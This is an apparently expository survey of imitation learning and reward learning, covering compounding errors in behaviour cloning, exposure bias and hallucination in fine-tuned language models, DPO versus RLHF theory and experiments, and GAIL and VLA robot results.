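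Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured error by how far the learner's actions are from the expert's. They constructed problems in which the learner's error when it is in control exceeds its error in the expert's situations by a factor of at least 1.05^H, up to a constant and a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. For 200 steps, the factor is about 17,000. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die away quickly both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The result applies to learners that don't know how the system responds, can't practise on it, and end up with a smooth policy that considers only the current state and whose random noise, if any, has the same distribution in every state.

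The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations aren't enough to tell which system the learner faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't copy the expert. A learner that does copy will therefore destabilise one of the systems, where its small errors grow at every step.

Several changes get around the result. The policy can commit to a short sequence of actions at a time (action chunking), or it can be a diffusion model, which generates actions by removing noise in stages. Roboticists already use both. In simulations of the hard system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain cloning drifted badly, diffusion policies did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Plain cloning can also succeed if the expert's runs are varied enough. But if the system is unstable when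 left alone, no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential error in the worst case.

The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning and other reward-based methods when they have only recorded demonstrations. Inferring a reward from those demonstrations gives no protection if the policy never practises.

### From the worst case to ordinary tasks

One bad problem is enough to prove a lower bound of this kind, so the bound can't predict the loss on a particular robot or game. An upper bound applies to every problem that meets its assumptions, but it may be far above the real loss. Theory can still identify the features that make a task dangerous for a copied policy.

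Spencer and colleagues sort tasks into three regimes by these features. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert, and more demonstrations drive the error towards zero. In the hard regime, it can't, and the learner reaches some situations the expert never visits, so someone has to query the expert. In the "Goldilocks" regime between them, the policy is imperfect but the demonstrations cover every situation at least occasionally. If the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the expert does, cloning loses at most uCεH. A developer with a simulator can find the situations the learner visits more often than the expert does and give the matching demonstrations more weight, which reduces the loss to order εH without new expert labels.

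Spencer and colleagues examined benchmarks that researchers had used to demonstrate compounding errors, and found that all of them were in the easy regime and that plain cloning did very well on them. These results are little evidence of how cloning would perform for a delivery robot on an icy pavement. But they do show that cloned policies don't normally suffer quadratic loss, and that when another method beats cloning on such a benchmark, the reason is something other than quadratic loss.

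### Exposure bias in text

A language model trained by SFT has the same mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias. During training it continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own. Suppose the hospital summariser begins "Your appointment is now on 3", which is the old date. The trainers' summaries all have the correct date at that point, so none shows what to write after the wrong one, and the model can't normally delete it.

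The theory formally applies to next-word prediction, which is a special case of behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell describe an early example of quadratic error growth, due to Kääriäinen (2006), in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. A system that gets one item in a thousand wrong on correct sequences gets about 18 in 200 wrong when it has to continue from its own output.

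Whether chatbots behave like that depends on which assumptions fit them. Words are discrete, so the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply directly, and SFT uses the logarithmic loss, which in the best case removes the penalty for length. But a network of limited size can't represent everything people write, so Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier is relevant.

The harm a slip does also varies more in text than the ban on deletion suggests. If a chatbot writes "3 March, or rather 10 March", a patient reading it still gets the right date. But if a program reads the first date and enters it in a calendar, the correction comes too late. Finished writing seldom shows how to make such a correction, because writers delete their mistakes before anyone sees them. Pretraining covers much messier text than the demonstrations, including arguments and corrections, so it probably supplies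 some of the examples of recovery that the demonstrations lack.

Exposure bias complicates any comparison between SFT and RLHF. The RL stage trains on the policy's own text, so it can reduce the mismatch between training and generation if the reward model scores that text sensibly. An improvement over SFT could then come entirely from on-policy data rather than from preferences. A fair control would apply DAgger to text, with an expert or a stronger model supplying the next words for the policy's own drafts.

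### Causal confusion

A copied policy can also go wrong by responding to the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose camera shows the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking very well from that light, so it learns to brake only when the light is already on. If the dashboard is hidden, the network has to learn to brake in response to a pedestrian in the road.

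To test this, they added the expert's previous action to what the policy could see in several control tasks and Atari games. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run on the tasks, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform equally well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra information had the lower error on held-out demonstrations but scored worse when it played.

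The same pattern appears in another group's results from a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But it covered only 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other policy, and needed human intervention more than twice as often, so a developer who chose by validation error would have picked the worse driver.

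Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. In these experiments the policy could observe every relevant variable, so no hidden variable distorted the link between situation and action. With unlimited data covering all situations, cloning would find the right rule. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because each action feeds into the next input. If they are right, broader data or a simulator can fix the problem. But they accept that more of the same demonstrations won't help if the expert acts on something the policy can't see.

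Some shortcuts persist with any amount of data because they solve the imitation problem exactly. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a network that could reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input. The same paper lists recent robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the spoken or written instruction. It calls these failures "a standing hazard" because researchers have had to find a separate fix for each case or query the expert, as DAgger does.

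A little feedback can settle which inputs a policy should use when the demonstrations leave this open. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any chosen subset of its inputs, then tested different subsets and kept the one that worked. They could judge the subsets by the reward the policy earned in the task or by querying an expert, which took far fewer queries than DAgger. A single score for a whole attempt is a crude signal, but it is enough to reveal that a driving policy that relies on the car's own brake light doesn't stop for pedestrians.

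### Copying answers that the model does not know

Another argument against pure imitation is specific to language models. In an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued that behaviour cloning isn't enough to prevent hallucination, the confident invention of facts. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg took up the argument the same year.

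Suppose a trainer answers a question about a minor composer with "She was born in 1843". If the model picked up this date in pretraining, SFT teaches it to state what it knows. If it didn't, the only way to reduce the loss is to give more probability to a date it has no evidence for, and the model learns to name a year for the next obscure composer too. If the trainer instead writes "I don't know", a model that does know the date learns to withhold it. The right demonstration depends on what the model knows, which the trainer can't see.

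A reward avoids this difficulty because it applies to the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − 3(1 − p) if it answers, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 75%. Training with this reward can teach the model to use its own uncertainty, even if nobody else can measure it.

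This works only if true answers earn more reward than false ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's ranking-based reward model at the time did not effectively signal how much more correct one answer was than another. The people ranking answers also sometimes lacked the information to check a claim. A persuasive fabrication could then score higher than an honest "I don't know", and RLHF would reinforce the fabrication it was supposed to remove.

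Experiments support the first half of the argument. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied how many of the answers in a fine-tuning set were new to the model. The model learned the new answers more slowly than those it already knew. As it learned them, it made more errors about other facts it had known before, though stopping training early avoided many of these errors.

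The second half of the claim, that the fix requires RL, is weaker. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. When those examples said "I don't know", the model learned to say so too. This is still imitation, but someone first has to test the model to find which questions are unfamiliar to it. The demonstrations therefore depend on the policy being trained, much as the expert's labels do in DAgger.

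## Theory: when a reward takes less human data to learn than a behaviour

A policy that copies actions needs demonstrations of what to do in every kind of situation it will meet. Ng and Russell argued in 2000 for learning the reward instead, because a reward usually describes a task more briefly than a policy does. Suppose a robot has a map of a maze with 400 cells and must reach one of them without crossing a wall. The reward only has to identify the goal, so there are 400 possible rewards. If a policy stores one of four directions for each cell, there are 4⁴⁰⁰ possible policies. In Foster and colleagues' bound for behaviour cloning, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. The natural logarithm is about 555 for the policies and 6 for the rewards, so by this rough count the reward takes about a ninetieth as many examples to learn.

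The robot then has to turn the reward into directions by planning on its map or by practising. The Gradient makes the same point about cars, that given the right reward, standard reinforcement learning can find a driving policy without any details of how people drive. The developer needs less human data but more computing or rollouts.

The argument also applies to preference comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a maze. A learner can infer the reward from seeing that people prefer some routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall to routes that cross a wall or miss the goal, but to learn the policy it needs comparisons that determine the best direction in every cell.

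All this assumes that the learner chooses from a small set of rewards. Abbeel and Ng made that assumption explicit by treating the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, which leaves one weight to learn for each feature. Developers of language models don't restrict the reward this way. Their reward model is typically as large as the policy and can represent functions just as complicated.

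### Why the reward model shouldn't help

Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of letter summaries. A reward model trained on them can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons and the pretrained network it started from. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The policy's rollouts add none, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same 1,000 comparisons. With enough computing power, a developer could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy.

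Swamy and colleagues cite results from academic, industrial and open-source groups in which online methods beat offline ones. An online method trains the policy on its own new outputs, scored by a reward model, while an offline method such as DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference comparisons. These results conflict with the argument that DPO should do at least as well as RLHF because it avoids losing information in a separate reward model.

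### The equivalence theorem

Under ideal conditions, the two routes do lead to the same place. The proof uses the fact that any policy is also a reward, because it gives each answer a log-probability that can serve as a score:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x).

This is an implicit reward. An explicit reward model outputs a separate number for the whole answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same reward functions, and every training stage reaches its optimum, learning a reward first produces the same policy as training directly on the comparisons. The simplest version of the proof replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness (entropy) and has three steps.

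1. Both routes look for the function that best fits the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and both search the same set of functions. The best explicit reward is therefore log π₂, where π₂ is the policy that direct training finds.
2. With the bonus for randomness, the best policy for a reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r).
3. Since exp(log π₂) = π₂, and the probabilities in π₂ already sum to one, RL returns π₂ itself.

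A second theorem extends the result to DPO and to RLHF with a KL penalty, provided the network can represent the best possible policy. Neither theorem depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that if a developer treats each demonstration as preferred to an answer the policy has just written, and uses a linear loss, the average gradient is exactly that of SFT. The policy's own answers contribute nothing on average, because raising the probability of everything the policy writes, in proportion to how often it writes it, leaves the policy unchanged. On-policy data therefore doesn't help without a way to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

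### A controlled comparison on Reddit posts

To find where the theory fails, Swamy and colleagues trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The policies and reward models all started from the same SFT model and learned from the same 93,000 or so human comparisons. Even the loss was the same, because the online method was a version of DPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. GPT-4o then judged each policy's summaries against human-written ones on 600 posts. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, in per cent, over three training runs:

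| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the comparisons | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes when both methods started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because on the smaller model a second pass over the human comparisons added 2.5 points, while a round of online training added 9.6. The reward model had learned something from the comparisons that DPO had not.

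With 600 posts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so small differences in the table mean little. Larger differences could partly reflect GPT-4o's judgments, which may differ from people's. As a check, Swamy and colleagues calculated how well the policies met the training objective, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference policy. A round of online training improved the DPO policy on that measure too.

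The experiment shows that rollouts can improve what a policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The online method needed up to 2.3 million extra summaries from the policy, but no one had to read them during training. The experiment can't show whether a comparison is worth more than a demonstration, because both methods used the same demonstrations in the SFT stage and the same human judgements afterwards.

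### Five other explanations

Swamy and colleagues examine five explanations for the gap before offering their own. They test some by experiment and address others only by argument. At least one of the five holds up.

The simplest explanation is that the policy's own outputs are inherently more useful to train on. Swamy and colleagues reply that a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels those outputs, so they carry no new human judgement. But this only restates the puzzle, because information that is redundant in principle can still be useful to a learner with limited computing.

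Another explanation for the gap is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO needs comparisons covering every answer the policy might write, whereas online methods need less coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but doubt that it is the whole cause, because adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the gap completely and their own online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation.

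Online training might also be an easier search problem. Redundant data can speed up a search, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier even though the original clues already determine the solution. If online training benefits from this, more reward-labelled summaries should help. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the training set by adding the prompts from the SFT dataset, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

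The fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, so Swamy and colleagues tested this by building a narrower dataset, using only summaries from their SFT model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. If varied data explained the gap, it should have shrunk, but DPO reached 56.8% and a round of online training on top of it still raised that to 65.2%.

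The last explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers than policies do. On held-out comparisons, the 1.4-billion-parameter explicit reward model had a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.526 for the implicit reward in DPO, where guessing would give 0.5. Likelihood depends on a model's confidence as well as its ranking, so DPO's figure may partly reflect underconfident predictions. But explicit models were also better at picking the best of up to 25 summaries, which depends only on ranking. Swamy and colleagues therefore don't reject this explanation, but they object that it doesn't show why two models with the same starting point and data should generalise differently.

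### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their own answer relies on the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good solution and recognising one. For example, checking a completed sudoku is much easier than completing it. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems a program can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly.

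The gap alone doesn't solve the puzzle, because a large reward model can represent complicated rewards as well as simple ones. A second premise is that neural networks, however large, learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, including a bias in gradient descent towards solutions with small weights. Reward training then tends to find a simple reward, even though the model isn't restricted to simple ones.

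RL returns the best policy for the reward it is given, so limiting the rewards to simple ones also limits the policies to those that are best for a simple reward. In the maze, if each of the 400 rewards has one best policy, learning a reward and then running RL means choosing among 400 policies. Training a policy directly means choosing among all 4⁴⁰⁰, including those that make no sense as a way of reaching any goal.

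A further theorem makes the shortcut precise. If the network can represent the optimal policy for every simple reward, then learning a simple reward and applying RL gives the policy that best fits the comparisons, out of all policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO would give the same result without RL if a developer could restrict it to those policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no way to do that except by learning the reward first.

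DPO also trains something that can be read as a reward, so it may seem odd that it can't take the same shortcut. The reason is that a policy writes one word at a time. To choose the next word, it needs to know how good all the possible endings are. With the bonus for randomness and no reference policy, the value of adding word a to the text so far, s, is

Q(s, a) = log(sum of exp(r) over all complete answers that begin with s and then a).

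In the earlier example of three hospital summaries, the rewards are 0 for café, 1 for date and 2 for full. If the café and full summaries begin with "Your" and the date summary begins with "Come", the value of "Your" is log(e⁰ + e²) = 2.13 and the value of "Come" is log(e¹) = 1, which gives "Your" a probability of 76%. These values depend on every summary that might follow the first word, although no reader would judge a summary by its first word. Computing the values from the reward requires solving an RL problem, while computing a policy from the values takes only a simple formula. DPO fits the values directly, so it has to learn from the comparisons a function that is more complicated than the reward.

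### Tests of the explanation

If the reward for summaries is simple, a small network should be able to learn it. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to choose the best of up to 25 summaries. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, even when the policy had 6.9 billion parameters and the reward model only 1.4 billion. A larger policy did produce better summaries. This fits the claim that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, but there may instead have been too few comparisons for the larger reward models to benefit from their size.

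If the explanation is right, online training should also lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. In the first of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons and the reference summaries. DPO won 21.9% of the time, and online DPO, starting from the DPO model, won 23.2%. The test used 6,000 posts, so the gap is unlikely to be this small by chance.

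They then made judging harder by ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. The reward model wasn't given the references, so judging perfectly would have required knowing the text of each one, and anyone who knew the text could write it out. DPO scored 0.354, online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of DPO scored 0.358, so DPO still had room to improve, but online training didn't improve it.

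These predictions could have failed, so they are the best evidence for the explanation, but they don't exclude every rival explanation. The policy wrote its samples with little randomness, so its 25 two-word summaries of a post may have been nearly identical, and using the reward model to choose between them would then make little difference. In the ROUGE-L test, the score depends on hidden text, which makes it hard for any reward model to predict, and nobody would expect online training with a poor reward model to help.

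Swamy and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons, and the advantage of online DPO stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. If a reward is easier to learn because it needs fewer examples, the advantage should eventually vanish with enough comparisons, because they would determine the policy everywhere. They infer that the dataset is far too small for that, and suggest that the reward models may become more complicated as data increases while remaining simpler than the policies. That is possible, but because their explanation allows for both a constant gap and a shrinking one, observing either gives it little support.

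This suggests using scarce comparisons to train a reward model when answers are easier to judge than to produce. Swamy and colleagues also expect a larger advantage on tasks that need long-range planning, such as extended conversations or work by AI agents, but their experiments don't cover such tasks. Their comparisons of online and offline training used policies of at most 2.8 billion parameters and one main task, with an AI judge for most of the results. They describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. The theorems assume that reward training finds simple rewards, which nobody has proved for real language models.

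### A rival account: surface wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a language model can learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to generate good answers. They accept that explicit reward models often rank answers better than implicit ones, but reject the closely related explanation that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also learn to generate good answers. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ and β both equal to 1, a model that produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank all correct answers above incorrect ones and still produce a correct one fewer than three times in a billion.

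Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once. These are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. They trained models of 1 billion parameters to tell correct trips from incorrect ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward generated no correct trips.

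They blame surface wording instead. Training an explicit reward changes a new answer's score according to how similar the network's internal representation of it is to those of the training answers, and these representations often capture meaning. An implicit reward also depends on the exact words. Raising the probability of "10 March" can lower the probability of "the 10th of March" in the same place, because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one. A summary with the right date can then lose reward because of its phrasing.

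In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both models ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the implicit model was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed most of the reworded answers in the wrong direction.

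They found a weaker version of the same pattern when they trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on general chat comparisons. Explicit rewards did better on familiar kinds of answer and on answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, but implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code. So an explicit reward generalises better to new wording, but not reliably to a new subject. These tests measured the accuracy of the reward, not the quality of a policy trained on it.

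The Hamiltonian result weakens Swamy and colleagues' account without refuting it. It shows that an implicit reward can judge answers well even when they are hard to generate. But Swamy and colleagues' claim is about how many comparisons learning takes, and in this task both models had enough data to reach at least 98%. A better test would reduce the number of training examples until one of the two models failed.

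The two accounts also share some predictions. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so a method that is too sensitive to exact words should lose little under it. Surface wording, rather than the difficulty of judging, could therefore explain why the advantage of online training vanished in that test.

### Bounds on the number of comparisons

Neither account says how many comparisons a developer needs. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derive rates for a simplified setting, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features and the policy's log-probabilities depend in a similar way on d_P features. With n comparisons and exact optimisation, the extra loss in true reward, compared with the best policy, is of order

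RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn).

Both methods also lose some reward by staying near the reference policy, and they lose more as β grows. The rates leave out constants and factors for how well the comparisons cover the features.

Suppose the reward has 10 features, the policy has 1,000 and β is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the error bounds with 10,000 comparisons are 0.03 for RLHF and 1 for DPO. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so the DPO bound guarantees nothing. With a million comparisons, the bounds are 0.003 and 0.01. They are equal at ten million, and beyond that DPO's is lower because it shrinks faster. Learning a reward therefore helps most when comparisons are scarce.

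This comparison depends on β. Nika and colleagues suggest reducing β for DPO as data accumulates, in proportion to √(d_P / n), which turns DPO's rate into √(d_P / n). The two methods then differ only in the number of features. In the example, DPO would need 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, and if the reward and policy had equally many features, neither method would have an advantage. This is Ng and Russell's argument in numerical form, and it shares the weakness of assuming that the reward is simpler than the policy. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why the reward might be simpler when the two networks are the same size.

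A simple reward model also leads to errors when it assumes the wrong form for the reward. Suppose the model can only use length and dates, but patients also care about tone. RLHF then has an error that no number of comparisons can remove. Nika and colleagues show that DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as data accumulates, although a lower β also means that DPO needs more comparisons.

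*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the policy's shortfall from the best achievable objective, reward minus the KL penalty, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), where n is the number of prompts, apart from logarithmic factors. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the shortfall. The proof assumes that the true reward for every answer is already available, so the bound covers the practice stage and not the number of human comparisons needed to learn the reward.

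The rate doesn't depend directly on the number of features, which is useful for large models, but it relies on strong assumptions. The reward must again be a weighted sum of known features. The training prompts must also cover those features so well that, for any new prompt and answer, the uncovered part shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Training by ordinary gradient steps takes about n² steps to match the n^(−1/2) rate, or n⁴ if each step uses a single random prompt. With 10,000 prompts, that is about 100 million steps or 10¹⁶ steps, respectively. Li and colleagues checked the rates only in simulations, some with 24 and 32 features.

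The coverage assumption matters most for unfamiliar tasks. If a summariser is trained only on hospital letters, the bound applies to a tax demand only if the features that make a good tax summary already appear in that training. Training on more hospital letters wouldn't add a feature that is missing from all of them.

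## Robot experiments: copying actions or inferring a reward

Researchers can use simulated robots to test directly whether inferring a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed, because they can give every method the same demonstrations and measure how well each policy does the task. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ran such a test on nine tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. Their method, GAIL, is related to inverse reinforcement learning and learns the reward and the policy together.

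### How GAIL makes a reward from demonstrations

GAIL trains two networks. The policy controls the robot. The discriminator receives a situation and the action taken in it, and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the policy rather than the expert. Training repeats three steps.

1. The policy performs the task, and the program records each situation and action.
2. The discriminator trains on these records and the expert's, so that D rises for the policy's pairs and falls for the expert's.
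3. The policy takes one RL step with −log D as its reward. A limit on the size of the step, much like PPO's, stops a noisy estimate from moving the policy too far.

A perfect discriminator would set D to the policy's share of the times a pair occurs. Suppose a particular push with the left leg makes up 3% of the expert's steps and 1% of the policy's. Then D is 0.25 and the push gets a reward of 1.39. If the policy makes the push three times as often as the expert, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. The policy can therefore increase its reward by doing more of whatever it does less often than the expert.

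GAIL's reward depends on the situation as well as the action, so it discourages the policy from drifting into situations the expert never visits. Behaviour cloning's loss is computed only on situations the expert visited. But when the policy matches the expert perfectly, the discriminator's output D is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns the same reward. That reward is useless for training on a new task, whereas Ng and Russell had in mind a description of the task that could be reused elsewhere. The GAIL experiments test whether inferring a reward reduces the number of demonstrations needed on one task, but not whether the reward transfers to another.

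### Results by number of demonstrations

Ho and Ermon's experts were policies trained by RL on each task's true reward. Each demonstration was an extract of about 50 steps, and all the methods used the same network design. The table gives average scores on six of the tasks for the smallest and largest numbers of demonstrations tested.

| Task (fewest, most) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Cloning, most | GAIL, most |
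|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4, 25) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah (4, 25) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
| Walker (4, 25) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant (4, 25) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (80, 240) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (4, 18) | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

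On the one-legged hopper, GAIL matched the expert with four demonstrations, while cloning barely beat random actions. Cloning came close to the expert with 25 demonstrations. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert 100, cloning scored 13 on the humanoid with 80 demonstrations and 59 with 240. GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size. All these tests used the task the policy had trained on. They support the claim that copying fails when demonstrations are few, but they don't show how either method handles a new kind of task.

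Cloning was also erratic. On the walker, it scored 5,947 with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25. For the larger tasks, each figure is apparently the average of 50 runs of a single trained policy, so one bad training run could explain the drop.

The result was reversed on Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, cloning scored −11.0 and GAIL did worse than random. Adding a bonus for randomness raised GAIL's score to −32.4, still well below cloning's. A plausible reason is that an arm slightly off course can still reach the target, whereas a walking robot that loses its balance falls over. Cloning's mistakes therefore matter less on such a task, while GAIL still requires training two networks against each other, which is harder.

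Inferring a reward did not guarantee good results either. Ho and Ermon also tested two older methods that, like Abbeel and Ng's, restrict the reward to a weighted combination of fixed features. On the ant, both scored far below random actions at every dataset size, and cloning scored much higher than either. On the humanoid, their scores stayed between about 5,100 and 5,400 regardless of the number of demonstrations. Their rewards were probably too simple to express what the expert was doing, and more demonstrations can't fix that.

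### The cost in practice

Four demonstrations of the hopper contain about 200 steps. GAIL took 25 million practice steps to learn from them and 75 million on the humanoid, while cloning took none. At 50 actions a second, a physical robot would have to move continuously for almost six days to take 25 million steps and for more than 17 days to take 75 million. GAIL removed the need to write a reward by hand, but Ho and Ermon acknowledge that it needed about as much practice as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

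They suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice needed. Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, instead modified GAIL to store its rollouts and train on them repeatedly, with the help of a critic, rather than discard them after each update. On five simulated tasks, including the hopper and the walker, their version needed between a tenth and a hundredth as many practice steps as GAIL. It generally took longer to run because it did more computation per step, so it makes sense for a physical robot but not for a fast simulator.

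### Why task length matters

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, derived bounds that fit much of this pattern. They give later rewards less weight, multiplying by a factor γ at each step, so a policy's score depends mainly on about T = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The policy's shortfall from the expert is then at most of order

cloning: T² √ε₁

GAIL: T √ε₂.

Here ε₁ measures how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's in the situations the expert encounters, and ε₂ measures how much the policy's joint distribution of situations and actions differs from the expert's. If both errors stay the same, raising T from 100 to 1,000 multiplies cloning's bound by 100 and GAIL's by 10. Cloning's bound is another form of the compounding error Ross and Bagnell described.

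The errors aren't interchangeable, though, because ε₂ already includes any drift away from the expert's situations, and GAIL has to practise to keep ε₂ small. Xu and colleagues therefore say that their result doesn't make GAIL better overall.

The bounds may also explain why cloning catches up. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy can represent it exactly, cloning's bound shrinks in proportion to T²/m, where m is the number of demonstrated steps. The part of GAIL's bound that comes from limited data shrinks more slowly, roughly as T/√m. Ignoring all other factors, cloning's bound is lower once m exceeds T², or 10,000 steps when T is 100. These are upper limits, so the crossover in practice could be elsewhere. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, with three expert trajectories on each of three simulated tasks, cloning did worse than GAIL when T was large.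 With many demonstrations, it was competitive.

A simple discriminator is less likely to overfit to a few demonstrations, but it may miss differences that affect the true reward. In the extreme case, a discriminator that gives every input the same score can't distinguish the expert's behaviour from any other. In the paper's tests, a moderate penalty on the discriminator's complexity worked better than a strong one or none.

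### Robot models that follow instructions

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers usually train them by SFT on demonstrations. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with PPO on OpenVLA, an open model, using a task in which a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate.

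The demonstrations came from a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. SFT improved with more demonstrations up to about 16,000, then levelled off. The RL policy started from a model trained on only 140 demonstrations and overtook the best SFT policy on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 practice steps. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs, with the drop from familiar conditions in brackets.

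| Test | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New table | 71.9 (6.2) | 84.4 (9.4) |
| Strong visual noise | 50.5 (27.6) | 66.7 (27.1) |
| New container | 61.5 (16.6) | 75.0 (18.8) |
| New object | 45.3 (32.8) | 71.4 (22.4) |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2 (10.9) | 89.1 (4.7) |
| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9 (44.2) | 79.7 (14.1) |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6 (49.5) | 74.5 (19.3) |

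RL scored higher than SFT on every test, but its generalisation gap was clearly smaller only on some. With a new table or container, RL's score fell at least as much as SFT's, so RL led there only because it had scored higher before the change. RL's advantage was largest when the movement itself changed. The RL policy had learned to recover from failed grasps, while the SFT policy carried on after missing the object, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no misses. Human demonstrations might have contained some, and training the SFT policy on the correct actions for situations where it had made mistakes, as in DAgger, might have closed part of the gap.

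The simulator supplied the reward, which was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it, so nobody had to infer it from demonstrations or comparisons. The experiment is therefore evidence for practising with a correct reward, but it does not show whether a learned reward would have worked as well.

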